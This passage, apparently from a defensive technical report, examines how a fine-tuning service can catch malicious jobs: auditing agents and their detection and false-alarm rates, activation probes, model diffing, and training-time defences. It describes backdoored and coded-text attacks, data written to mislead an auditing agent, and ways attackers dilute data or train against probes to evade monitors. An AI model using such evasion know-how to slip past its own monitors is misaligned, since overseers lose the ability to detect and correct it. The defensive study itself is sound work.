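| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
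| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and programming | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 19.4% of attacks with the standard benchmark alone and 23.1% with the dataset alone. It detected 47.7% with the dataset, questions and adapted tests together, and 56.2% with the full set of tools. With the full set, it detected each of the eight attacks in at least some audits, including the two that used coded text, the method that had evaded all three of the usual checks in 2024.

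### Why more tools did not always help

Questioning the two models was almost useless without access to the dataset, and combining it with dataset inspection slightly lowered the detection rate. A model with conditional behaviour answers ordinary questions normally, so an agent that rightly suspected the data may see those answers and drop its suspicion.

Better tools also uncover real faults in legitimate models. Egler and colleagues note that a strong enough auditor can get even a harmless model to misbehave. Since fine-tuning on ordinary data often weakens refusals a little, a more persistent search raises scores for honest customers as well as attackers.

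An agent may also use a good tool badly. The agent in this experiment sometimes used its programming tool only to pick random line numbers or write notes to itself. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, compared 13 sets of tools and found the same problem, which it calls the tool-to-agent gap. A tool may produce accurate evidence when tested alone but not help the agent find the hidden behaviour. Anthropic explains that agents sometimes underuse a tool or fail to turn its evidence into the right hypothesis. A tool's usefulness also depends heavily on how the audited model was trained.

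Some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance. Adding the summary to the adapted benchmark cut the detection rate at 1% false positives from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding programming then raised it to 56.2%. Neither tool is likely to have had so large an effect. The last two sets of tools have the same AUROC, and their detection rates at 5% false positives differ by less than a percentage point.

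The scoring is probably the cause. With only 100 audits of legitimate jobs, a 1% false positive rate allows one false alarm. If two or three legitimate audits get very high scores, the operator has to raise the cut-off above them, and a large group of attacks that scored 9 can fall below it. The 56.2% figure could be just as sensitive to a few audits as the 4.2% figure. The set with adapted tests but no summary or programming may be the safer choice, because it had the highest AUROC and caught 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms.

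### The hardest attacks to detect

Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate. Its dataset consisted of numbers, so the agent had little to base an adapted test on. When the agent did flag the job, it had often become suspicious of the prompts' request for "just the numbers" and used that wording to get harmful replies. In one audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 4.3% of benchmark prompts, slightly fewer than the original model's 5.3%, but the agent still gave it a score of 6. The agent seems to have based that score more on a general suspicion of the data than on specific evidence of an attack.

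An agent can also miss a few harmful examples in a large file because it never reads them. If 1% of the examples are harmful and the agent reads 20 at random, it has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. The summary tool solved this problem in the experiment because the smaller model reads every example. It would help less with harm that is visible only when comparing examples from different groups of 100.

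Of the two attacks with coded text, the agent had more trouble with the one that required it to follow the order of words over a long passage. A more capable model might overcome this limit.

The attack with a trigger received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included text about sleeper agents, from which Claude learned to treat them as dangerous. If so, the agent may do worse against an attack that nobody has written about. All eight attacks came from published research, and a future attacker may not use any of them.

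### Why legitimate jobs scored high

Sample reports on the five legitimate jobs gave Alpaca a risk score of 2, HelpSteer 3, the Kashmiri texts 4, and the protein and teaching-code jobs 6 each. None would reach the cut-off of 9 that produced the 1% false positive rate. But an operator that lowered the cut-off to 6 to catch more attacks would have stopped two of the five jobs.

Some of the high scores were justified. The original model refused to assess whether proteins could be used as weapons, while the model trained on proteins and diseases gave an analysis, which was a real change even though the customer hadn't asked for it. The model trained on Kashmiri tried to answer questions about bombs in that language, though its answers were mostly gibberish.

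Other scores depended on what the agent considered dangerous. It treated the protein model's short, confident answers as medical misinformation, although the model had been trained to give short answers. The model trained on teaching code had learned to write insecure programs, as the customer intended, but it also wrote them for people who hadn't asked for them.

These cases show a problem with using one score for two purposes. The agent is instructed to rate how dangerous the model is, and the experiment then uses that score to decide whether the customer is an attacker. But an honest biology company can end up with a dangerous model. The operator would want to withhold that model, but it should help the company repair it rather than close its account, as it should for an attacker. A better audit would report the danger and the evidence of intent separately.

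The customer's stated purpose could help with the second question. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a short brief describing what the fine-tuning was meant to change, and asked whether the fine-tuning had changed anything else that mattered for security. The models under review were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small open-weight model, and some contained a backdoor that made their code contact the wrong web address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of the 47 models with this backdoor, but only one when the brief said the change of address was intended.

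That is the right result if the brief is true. But on a hosted service the customer would write the brief, and an attacker could write one to justify whatever the audit is likely to find. An operator could still use a brief to explain harmless oddities, as long as it never accepted one as justification for a model that gives instructions for making weapons.

### What five legitimate jobs can show

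The 1% false positive rate in Egler and colleagues' experiment comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. If those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. For an operator with 10,000 jobs, that range means about 3 to 540 false alarms.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the agent audited only five jobs, 20 times each. If 10% of honest customers had data that the agent reliably mistakes for an attack, a random sample of five customers would include none of them 59% of the time, and auditing the same five again wouldn't reveal the problem. Even if none of the five jobs reliably causes a false alarm, up to 45% of all honest jobs might do so.

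False alarms do seem to cluster in this way. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a method for finding planted biases on 48 clean models, using three random seeds. The method flagged one model in the first run, two in the second and one in the third, and the same model was among those flagged each time. This model had picked up the word "record" from one of its training tasks and used it in almost every reply on that task, which the method wrongly flagged as a planted bias. An auditor with access to the dataset could have found this explanation.

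Bulut used a better sample of 320 clean models, each trained with its own data and random seed. The reviewing model flagged seven (2.2%), which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate between about 1% and 4.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an operator would have to audit about 300 different legitimate jobs without a false alarm, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

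No outside researcher is likely to have 3,000 realistic customer datasets, but an operator can run the agent on its past jobs, nearly all of which were presumably legitimate. It should also set the cut-off on one group of jobs and measure the false positive rate on another. Egler and colleagues set their cut-off using the same audits they reported results for, which tends to make results look better than they would on new jobs.

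### The operator's arithmetic

Suppose 10 of an operator's 10,000 jobs are attacks. An auditor with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch about 6 of them. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate jobs, so only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be an attack.

In general, if π is the share of jobs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

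πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Before the audit, each job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack. A flag raises this chance to about 1 in 19, which is a good reason to investigate but not to ban the customer. A pass lowers it only to about 1 in 2,300, so an operator shouldn't assume a job is safe because it passed.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were attacks, more than a third of the flagged jobs would be real attacks. An operator could get closer to that figure by concentrating its audits on jobs that are suspicious for other reasons, but it would miss attacks among the rest.

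Lowering the cut-off would help only slightly. According to the table, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% increases the detection rate with all tools only from 56.2% to 60.1%. In this example, the operator would face about 400 more false alarms and could expect to catch 0.4 more attacks, or roughly 1,000 false alarms for each extra attack.

### Human review

A precision of one in 19 is less of a problem if a person checks every flag. An operator with 10,000 jobs would have about 106 to review. If the reviewers judged 90% of attacks and 90% of legitimate jobs correctly, they would stop five attacks and wrongly block about ten honest customers, compared with 100 if the operator acted on the agent's score alone.

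Whether people can reach 90% depends on what they have to work with. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers read datasets and chose which of eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several behaviours. The researchers usually spent under three minutes on a dataset, so a professional reviewer with more time might do better.

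GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, but this overstates its skill, because it identified the behaviour each dataset had been selected for in only 57% of cases. When it missed that behaviour, it usually answered that the model would resist being shut down, which happened to be true of 67% of the datasets. All three of the GPT-5.6 models that Ye and colleagues used as auditors missed the intended behaviour in 20% of the full collection of datasets. Larger models weren't always better.

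Every dataset in the study also had a side effect, so the study did not test the decision that matters most to an operator, which is whether a dataset has one at all. In Chen and colleagues' forecasting test, which included harmless cases, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance when it only read the data. Neither people nor current models seem able to settle a disputed case by reading the data alone.

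Reviewers on a fine-tuning service can, however, check the agent's report without relying on the data, because the report contains the prompts the agent sent and both models' replies. They can rerun the prompts and see whether the original model refuses and the fine-tuned model complies. Checking a specific claim like this is much easier than searching for an unknown behaviour. Rerunning prompts wouldn't catch the four attacks that the agent passed, because no reviewer would see them.

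Reviewers would also need to know how the customer meant to use the fine-tuned model. A reviewer who finds that the protein model assesses proteins as weapons has confirmed the agent's evidence, but still doesn't know whether the customer wanted that ability. The operator could withhold the model and ask the customer for an explanation without accusing anyone.

### Auditing the same job several times

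An agent can fixate on a few examples, and its score for the same job varies from one audit to the next. Egler and colleagues therefore had a second agent review ten audits of a job, investigate further and give the final score. With only the dataset and questions as tools, this approach detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

Running many auditors is practical only because they are software. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that a human auditor can't repeat an investigation without remembering the answer, while any number of agents can start from the same point. Another agent can then compare their findings and check any that conflict.

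Repeating an audit still has limits. If ten audits each independently flagged 56.2% of attacks and 1% of legitimate jobs, holding back every job that at least three of them flagged would catch 98% of attacks and wrongly stop about one legitimate job in 9,000. The second agent did much worse, detecting only 55.8% of attacks even at a 5% false positive rate. Audits of one job share the same data, the same auditing model and probably many of the same mistakes, so when one audit misses an attack, the others often will too.

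### When attackers try again

Retries help attackers against an audit just as they do against a safety evaluation. If each attempt independently has a 43.8% chance of getting past the audit, an attacker has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 94% chance in five.

Repeated attempts also help the operator, because the agent has a 92% chance of flagging at least one attack in three. If the operator closes the account after the first confirmed attack, an attacker who is caught cannot retry on that account, and the chance of success stays at 43.8%. The operator should also re-examine the customer's earlier jobs, including models already in use, because an earlier attack may have gone undetected.

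This works only if the operator can connect the attempts. An attacker who opens a new account each time starts with a clean record, and may have learned enough from earlier rejections to make the next attempt harder to detect.

### Cost and manipulation

An audit with the dataset and questions took several minutes and about 24 steps, and cost around $1. The fine-tuning jobs in the experiment cost $120 on average, so the audit added less than 1% to the cost. Audits with more tools take longer and cost more. The approach with a second agent needs ten ordinary audits before the review begins, so it costs at least $10 per job, or $100,000 for 10,000 jobs.

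An operator could reasonably charge the cost of the audit to a customer who spends $120. That charge would be harder to justify for very small jobs, which can cost less than a dollar and still do damage. Exempting them would give attackers an obvious way around the audit. The operator could use a cheaper first check to select jobs for the full audit, but any attack the check missed would then escape the audit too.

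The attacker also writes much of what the agent reads, so a dataset could include text meant to distract the agent or convince it that the data is harmless. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also expect problems with datasets that the agent can't understand at all.

A content classifier that only sorts text is less vulnerable to this kind of manipulation than an agent that follows instructions. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping at least one test that the data can't influence, such as the standard benchmark, and by having a separate model check the final report against the recorded replies. An attempt at manipulation would also be strong evidence of an attack if the operator noticed it, because an insurer has no reason to include a message to a safety auditor in a file of claims.

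The operator needs an auditing model that won't refuse the work. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on the more capable Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to discuss some of the dangerous material. Newer models have the same problem. When Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to test whether other models would follow harmful instructions, OpenAI's safeguards blocked many of its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. An operator can exempt its own auditor from such safeguards, but an outside auditor would need the operator's permission.

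### Newer auditing tools

An auditing model from 2025 achieved the 56.2% detection rate, and a stronger one would probably do better. Egler and colleagues found that results varied by model. With the dataset and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%, both at a 1% false positive rate. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, gave legitimate jobs low scores but failed to bring out the harmful behaviour in the attacks. Studies from 2026 test new tools and different sets of models, so they don't show how much a newer auditor would improve on 56.2%.

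In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make fine-tuned models describe what they had learned. They trained hundreds of versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single LoRA adapter that made all of them report their own behaviour. An operator can add the same adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask it about itself. Training the adapter takes much more compute than using it, but it only has to be done once for each base model, which suits a service that offers a few base models to thousands of customers.

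The researchers tested the correction on nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B that answered harmful requests in coded text. Another model condensed the answers into five guesses about each version's hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and at least one run succeeded for seven of the nine versions. The answers disclosed that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but didn't mention the code.

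This figure is close to Egler and colleagues' 56.2% only by coincidence. It measures how often one of five guesses is right about a model known to be bad, and has no false positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces many false alarms, because models without a hidden behaviour tend to falsely report one drawn from the correction's training data. On *AuditBench*, an agent with the correction identified 59% of hidden behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Every model in that benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so those results don't measure false alarms either.

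This kind of self-report would be most useful to a fine-tuning operator as a source of hypotheses. If a self-report describes obeying harmful requests, the auditing agent can compare the model's behaviour with the original model's and discard the claim if the two behave alike. This would remove many invented behaviours before they affected a customer.

Other tools examine the change in the weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the reviewing model caught most backdoors this way in fully fine-tuned models, but none of the 48 in models trained with LoRA, which some operators use. When it was instead given a short comparison of the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on six example tasks, it flagged 41 of those 48 models and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned ones. Comparing outputs takes less work and did at least as well in both cases. The paper didn't test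 an attacker who knew about the method.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.995 for telling harmful from harmless weight changes when only 5% of the training was harmful. The method compares each change with known harmful and harmless examples, so it may do worse on new kinds of attack. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* offers two other ways to isolate what fine-tuning changed, one of which needs access to the weights. Egler and colleagues recommend adding such tools to their agent, along with probes that read internal activations.

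More information can also change an agent's results in unexpected ways. Slater and colleagues gave automated auditors either a real software project or records of the audited model's past behaviour. For two of three kinds of misbehaviour, neither had a consistent effect. For the third, cheating on impossible programming tasks, the records raised the average score in one pairing of models from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. A short description of the relevant benchmark, without records, produced most of that increase.

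An operator that changes its auditor's instructions, tools or underlying model therefore can't assume that the old cut-off still gives the same false positive rate. It has to measure the rate again by running the new version on a large set of past jobs before using it to hold back customers' models.

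## Reading the model's internal activations

A model's operator has access to its activations, the numbers the model computes between receiving a prompt and writing a reply. These may reveal that the model is processing a dangerous subject even when the prompt and reply look harmless. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built did not have access to activations.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. The model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations depend on the text, and texts about similar subjects tend to produce similar activations.

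A linear probe turns one of these lists into a probability. It multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results, and passes the total through a function called a sigmoid:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sigmoid converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%.

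To train the probe, the operator runs prompts labeled harmful or harmless through the model and records the activations at one layer. It then adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the same kind of loss that Anthropic used for its output classifier, but with one score per prompt instead of one per token. The language model doesn't change. Because a prompt has many tokens, the operator must also choose which activations to use. Some probes use only those at the last token, while others average over the whole prompt.

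Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier. But only someone who runs the model can use a probe. Outside auditors and customers usually get only text through the API, so a customer can't calculate a probe's score for a planned attack.

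### Probes against coded attacks

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) say that the operator of a hosted fine-tuning service should catch as much harm as possible without reducing the benefit legitimate customers get from their models.

The researchers built a benchmark with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. It includes six ordinary fine-tuning jobs, 57 smaller ones on separate school and university subjects, and seven attacks that taught the model to exchange coded messages. They trained a single probe on activations from eight of the fine-tuned models, four honest and four malicious. For testing, they held back three honest datasets and three codes. Two of those codes resembled codes in the probe's training data, and the third belonged to a family that was not in that data.

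The table shows the share of harmful coded prompts that each monitor caught. The column for familiar codes gives each monitor's worst result.

| Monitor | Familiar codes, worst result | New code A, known family | New code B, known family | New family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 87.4% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Separate Claude model reading the text | 45.8% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
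| OpenAI's moderation model | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The Claude model and the self-judging model did slightly better than the probe when the text was obviously encoded. They did much worse when the coded message looked like ordinary prose, even though they had been instructed to watch for hidden messages. The probe was the only monitor without a serious weakness on any of the seven codes.

Every prompt that Youstra and colleagues sent to the malicious models was harmful, so a probe that only recognised coded text would have scored as well as one that recognised harm. The probe classified at least 99.6% of prompts correctly on the honest models, but those models hadn't learned a code. A fairer control would be a model that uses a code for something innocent, like the manufacturer's part numbers.

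The probe's performance also depended on its training examples. When the researchers trained it only on plain text, it had limited success with unfamiliar codes. Adding a single family of codes to the training data improved it dramatically. They didn't test the probe against attackers who adapted to it, or against the attack by Davies and colleagues that extracts answers to multiple-choice questions.

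### Does a model have to represent what it discusses?

Probes can catch a disguised attack only if the model represents the dangerous subject internally while helping with it. It probably must in most cases, because to tell the attacker anything new, the model has to use what it learned about the real substance before fine-tuning, and that requires some internal link between the substance and its code name. An attacker could train a model to repeat that K7 goes in before R2 without the model ever connecting K7 to anything dangerous. A probe would then find nothing, but the model could only repeat what the attacker had already written in the dataset.

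Activations depend on the fine-tuned weights as well as the text, so the manufacturer's model and the attacker's model could produce the same sentence about K7 with different activations. A probe could therefore distinguish the two models even when a classifier that only reads text could not.

The argument doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will find the difference. The information might be in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out. To see how widely the information was spread, Youstra and colleagues trained a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this 500 times. The new probes worked almost as well for the first 100 rounds and stayed better than chance until around round 300. Information about harm was therefore spread across many directions in that model, but any single probe used only one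 of them and could miss harm that appeared along the others.

Some harmful behavior may not involve a dangerous subject that a probe could detect in the model's activations. If an attacker splits a harmful project into innocent requests, the model can answer each one without representing the project. A probe trained on weapons may also miss a model that flatters its users or gives bad car maintenance advice.

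### When fine-tuning moves the activations

A probe trained on the original model may stop working after fine-tuning, because the new weights produce different activations for the same prompt. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes looked for harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and signs of refusal. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests, or 54% when the model had first been compressed. In about one test in seven, it fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

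Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information instead of erasing it. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, finds a matrix A that converts the new activations h′ back into approximately the old ones, and gives the original probe Ah′ instead of h′. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although recovering half of the lost performance was enough to count as a repair.

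A probe can become unusable if its scores shift, even if it still ranks prompts correctly. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would cause a rise that large. The AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks prompts, never changed by more than 0.0058, so an operator that checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

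The operator can correct this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold. It should use its own prompts, not the customer's traffic, because an attacker could add harmful prompts to that traffic to raise the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so ten harmful prompts with very high scores would push it up. When Shire and Kim simulated this, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

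These repairs require little enough compute to run after every fine-tuning job, but they rely on prompts that the operator already has. An operator who realigns a probe using ordinary English may still not know how it behaves on text in a secret code that the attacker trained the model to use.

### Telling experts from attackers

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted frontier model. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. They focused on cyberattacks, where a dangerous request can look much like a legitimate one from a security engineer. The table compares a simple linear probe, the more elaborate probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

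| Result | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks reworded as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

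The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averaged over every token, so a few harmful lines barely changed the score. The selected probe averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Sending the 8% of prompts with the most uncertain scores to Gemini reduced the overall error further.

The selected probe flagged legitimate security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary requests. The researchers accepted this deliberately when they set the thresholds, weighting a false alarm on an ordinary request 25 times as heavily as one on a security question. That makes sense for a general chatbot, but not for a security company that has fine-tuned a model for its own staff, because most of its requests would be legitimate security questions. A probe for a dangerous subject doesn't identify who is asking or why, so an operator would also need to know something about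 the customer.

Anthropic also ran its probe on a hosted frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but neither company tested its probes on models that customers had fine-tuned. The evidence on fine-tuned models comes from open-weight models.

### Training against the probe

An attacker might try to fine-tune a model so that its activations look harmless. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how this can happen in Llama 3 8B, a small open model. When researchers trained the model to lower a fixed probe's score, all its activations shifted in the same direction until harmful replies fell on the safe side of the probe's threshold. But the activations for harmful and harmless replies were still easy to separate, and probes that the researchers kept updating during training continued to work.

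Unlike those researchers, a customer of a hosted service can't see the activations or calculate the probe's score, though blocked requests would give some indirect feedback. Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controlled the whole update. In three of five runs, the attacker reduced detection of one of three kinds of harm without triggering either of two routine checks, but a further check with labelled harmful prompts exposed the change each time. An operator should therefore update its probes after each job, a step that *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) supports, and test them on known harmful prompts before relying on them.

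### Traces of fine-tuning

An operator can also compare activations before and after fine-tuning to find out what a model has learned, an approach called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

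δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on web texts and calculated the difference in their activations at each token j, δⱼ = h′ⱼ − hⱼ, where hⱼ is from the original model and h′ⱼ is from the fine-tuned one. They then translated δⱼ into the words it most resembled. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included words such as "culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with cakes. The researchers also added a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which pushed the text towards the subject of the training data.

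They tested this on 33 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 received these results, put up to five prompts to both models, and identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation differences did so in 39%. In one case of subliminal learning, a model had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, and the agent identified the preference without prompting the model. This is encouraging because subliminal learning was the hardest attack for the auditing agent without access to activations, but the result comes from a single model.

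The traces are strong partly because every example in each dataset was about the same subject. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and at a one-to-one ratio the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. An attacker could dilute a dataset in the same way, although in some models this also made the intended training less effective.

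*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) got better results on diluted data by comparing the models' outputs. Across many ordinary texts, the method finds the tokens whose scores rise most after fine-tuning and counts how often each one appears. It beat the activation method at every level of dilution tested, up to two unrelated texts for each training example. On models with hidden biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases.

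Both methods identify what a model learned, but they do not establish whether it is harmful. A model fine-tuned by an insurer, for example, should show traces of insurance claims. The operator has the dataset, though, and can check whether the traces match it. Traces of cats or weapons in a model fine-tuned on a file of numbers would warrant further investigation.

Changes in the weights can also guide monitoring while the model is in use. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most, then measures how closely the activations for each prompt line up with them. A measurement outside the usual range raises an alarm. In nine sets of open models with backdoors, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the replies that followed a trigger, with false positives below 1%. It needs no examples of the attack, but the usual range expands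 after each alarm to include the new value, so an operator who ignored the first alarm might not get another.

Part of any difference between two models is harmless, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists tracing a particular feature to the fine-tuning as a challenge for model diffing. Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove the harmless part by training a copy of the original model to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Any large difference that remains on other prompts may point to hidden behaviour. The extra training takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning job.

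*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The best method, which used weights, placed a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This score compares methods and isn't a detection rate, because a real operator wouldn't know which word to look for. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and found that two apparent detections were only signs of ordinary fine-tuning.

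No method withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor. Some changes to the training defeated the activation and output methods but not the weight-based ones, while others defeated only the weight-based methods. All of these changes required control over the training process or the finished weights, which a hosted customer doesn't have. An operator can also run all three kinds of comparison on the same job, so an attacker who can only supply data would have to find a dataset that creates a backdoor none of them detects.

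## Limiting what training can change

All the checks described so far depend on detecting an attack. But the operator also runs the training, so it can try to make harmful examples ineffective even when data screening misses them. It can change how much the model learns from each example, restrict what training can alter, or repair the model afterwards.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest method is to add safety examples, which pair dangerous requests with refusals, to the customer's data. The model then learns to refuse such requests while it learns the customer's task. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 refinement called Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on the safety examples. Lisa also penalises large changes in the weights since the last switch, so that training on one dataset doesn't undo the effect of training on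 the other. In the paper's tests, Lisa took no longer than ordinary fine-tuning but needed about a third more memory.

Safety examples mainly teach the model to refuse requests that resemble them, so behaviour that depends on a cue can survive training on them. To reduce this risk, the SafeStyle method matches some safety examples to the style of the customer's data. This might help when the cue is a visible format, such as Python code, but probably not when it is an unusual topic or a combination of conditions.

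### Reducing the influence of harmful examples

In ordinary training, every example in a batch has the same weight. Antibody gives less weight to examples that the model is inclined to refuse. For each example i, it compares the probability of the customer's target reply with the probability of a stock refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

rᵢ = log [p(aᵢ | uᵢ) / p(refusal | uᵢ)]

It then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 across the batch, and uses them to update the model:

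wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

θ_new = θ − (η/L) Σᵢ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ

For example i, uᵢ is the user's message, aᵢ is the target reply, and ℓᵢ is the loss. The index j runs over all the examples in the batch, θ is the model's current weights, η is the step size, and L is the length of a reply in tokens. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in which changing the weights raises ℓᵢ fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss.

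Suppose a batch has 15 ordinary examples with a score of 2 and one harmful example with a score of −2. The harmful example gets about 0.12% of the total weight, compared with 6.25% in ordinary training.

With Antibody, the operator also trains the model before any customer uses it, so that a small step of harmful training barely improves its fit to harmful examples and it still refuses harmful requests afterwards. After ordinary training on a maths task with 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 23.9% of dangerous prompts. The first part of the preparation reduced this to 13.0%, the weighting to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training to 1.2%.

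The preparation took 5.8 hours instead of 1, but an operator needs to do it only once for each base model. Every fine-tuning job also took about 77% longer, and the total extra time would be substantial on a large service.

Antibody could also make fine-tuning less effective for some honest customers. If the model tends to refuse the insecure code in a university's security course, Antibody would give those examples little weight, and the university could pay for training that made little use of its data. Nguyen and colleagues tested film reviews, news, school maths and general instructions, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

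### Holding the model's activations in place

An operator could instead limit how far training moves the weights. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to the original ones. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the original weights barely changed (0.90 to 0.88), but the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%. Ordinary task training moved the weights more than twice as far. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its danger. A model has so many weights that many different small changes can remove its refusals.

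Safety Anchor restricts the model's activations at the last layer, which directly determine the next word. Before training, the operator runs a few dangerous questions, called anchors, through the original model and stores the last-layer activations. During training it adds a penalty if the activations for those questions change:

total loss = task loss + λ · (1/K) Σₖ ‖h(xₖ) − h₀(xₖ)‖²

K is the number of anchors and xₖ is one of them. h₀(xₖ) is the list of the original model's activations at the end of that question, and h(xₖ) is the corresponding list from the model being trained. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lu and colleagues used λ = 50 and eight anchors.

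With 10% harmful data, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 55.9% of dangerous prompts when the penalty applied at layer 30, but to only 5.8% when it applied at layer 32, the last layer. Later layers can apparently undo a restriction on an earlier one.

A single anchor worked almost as well as eight, probably because the original model produces similar last-layer activations for many dangerous questions. In one measurement, the average distance of these activations from an anchor was 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless questions. Holding one point in place therefore affects nearby questions but not most harmless ones. The penalty directly affects how the reply begins, and only indirectly affects the rest.

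### Repairing selected layers afterwards

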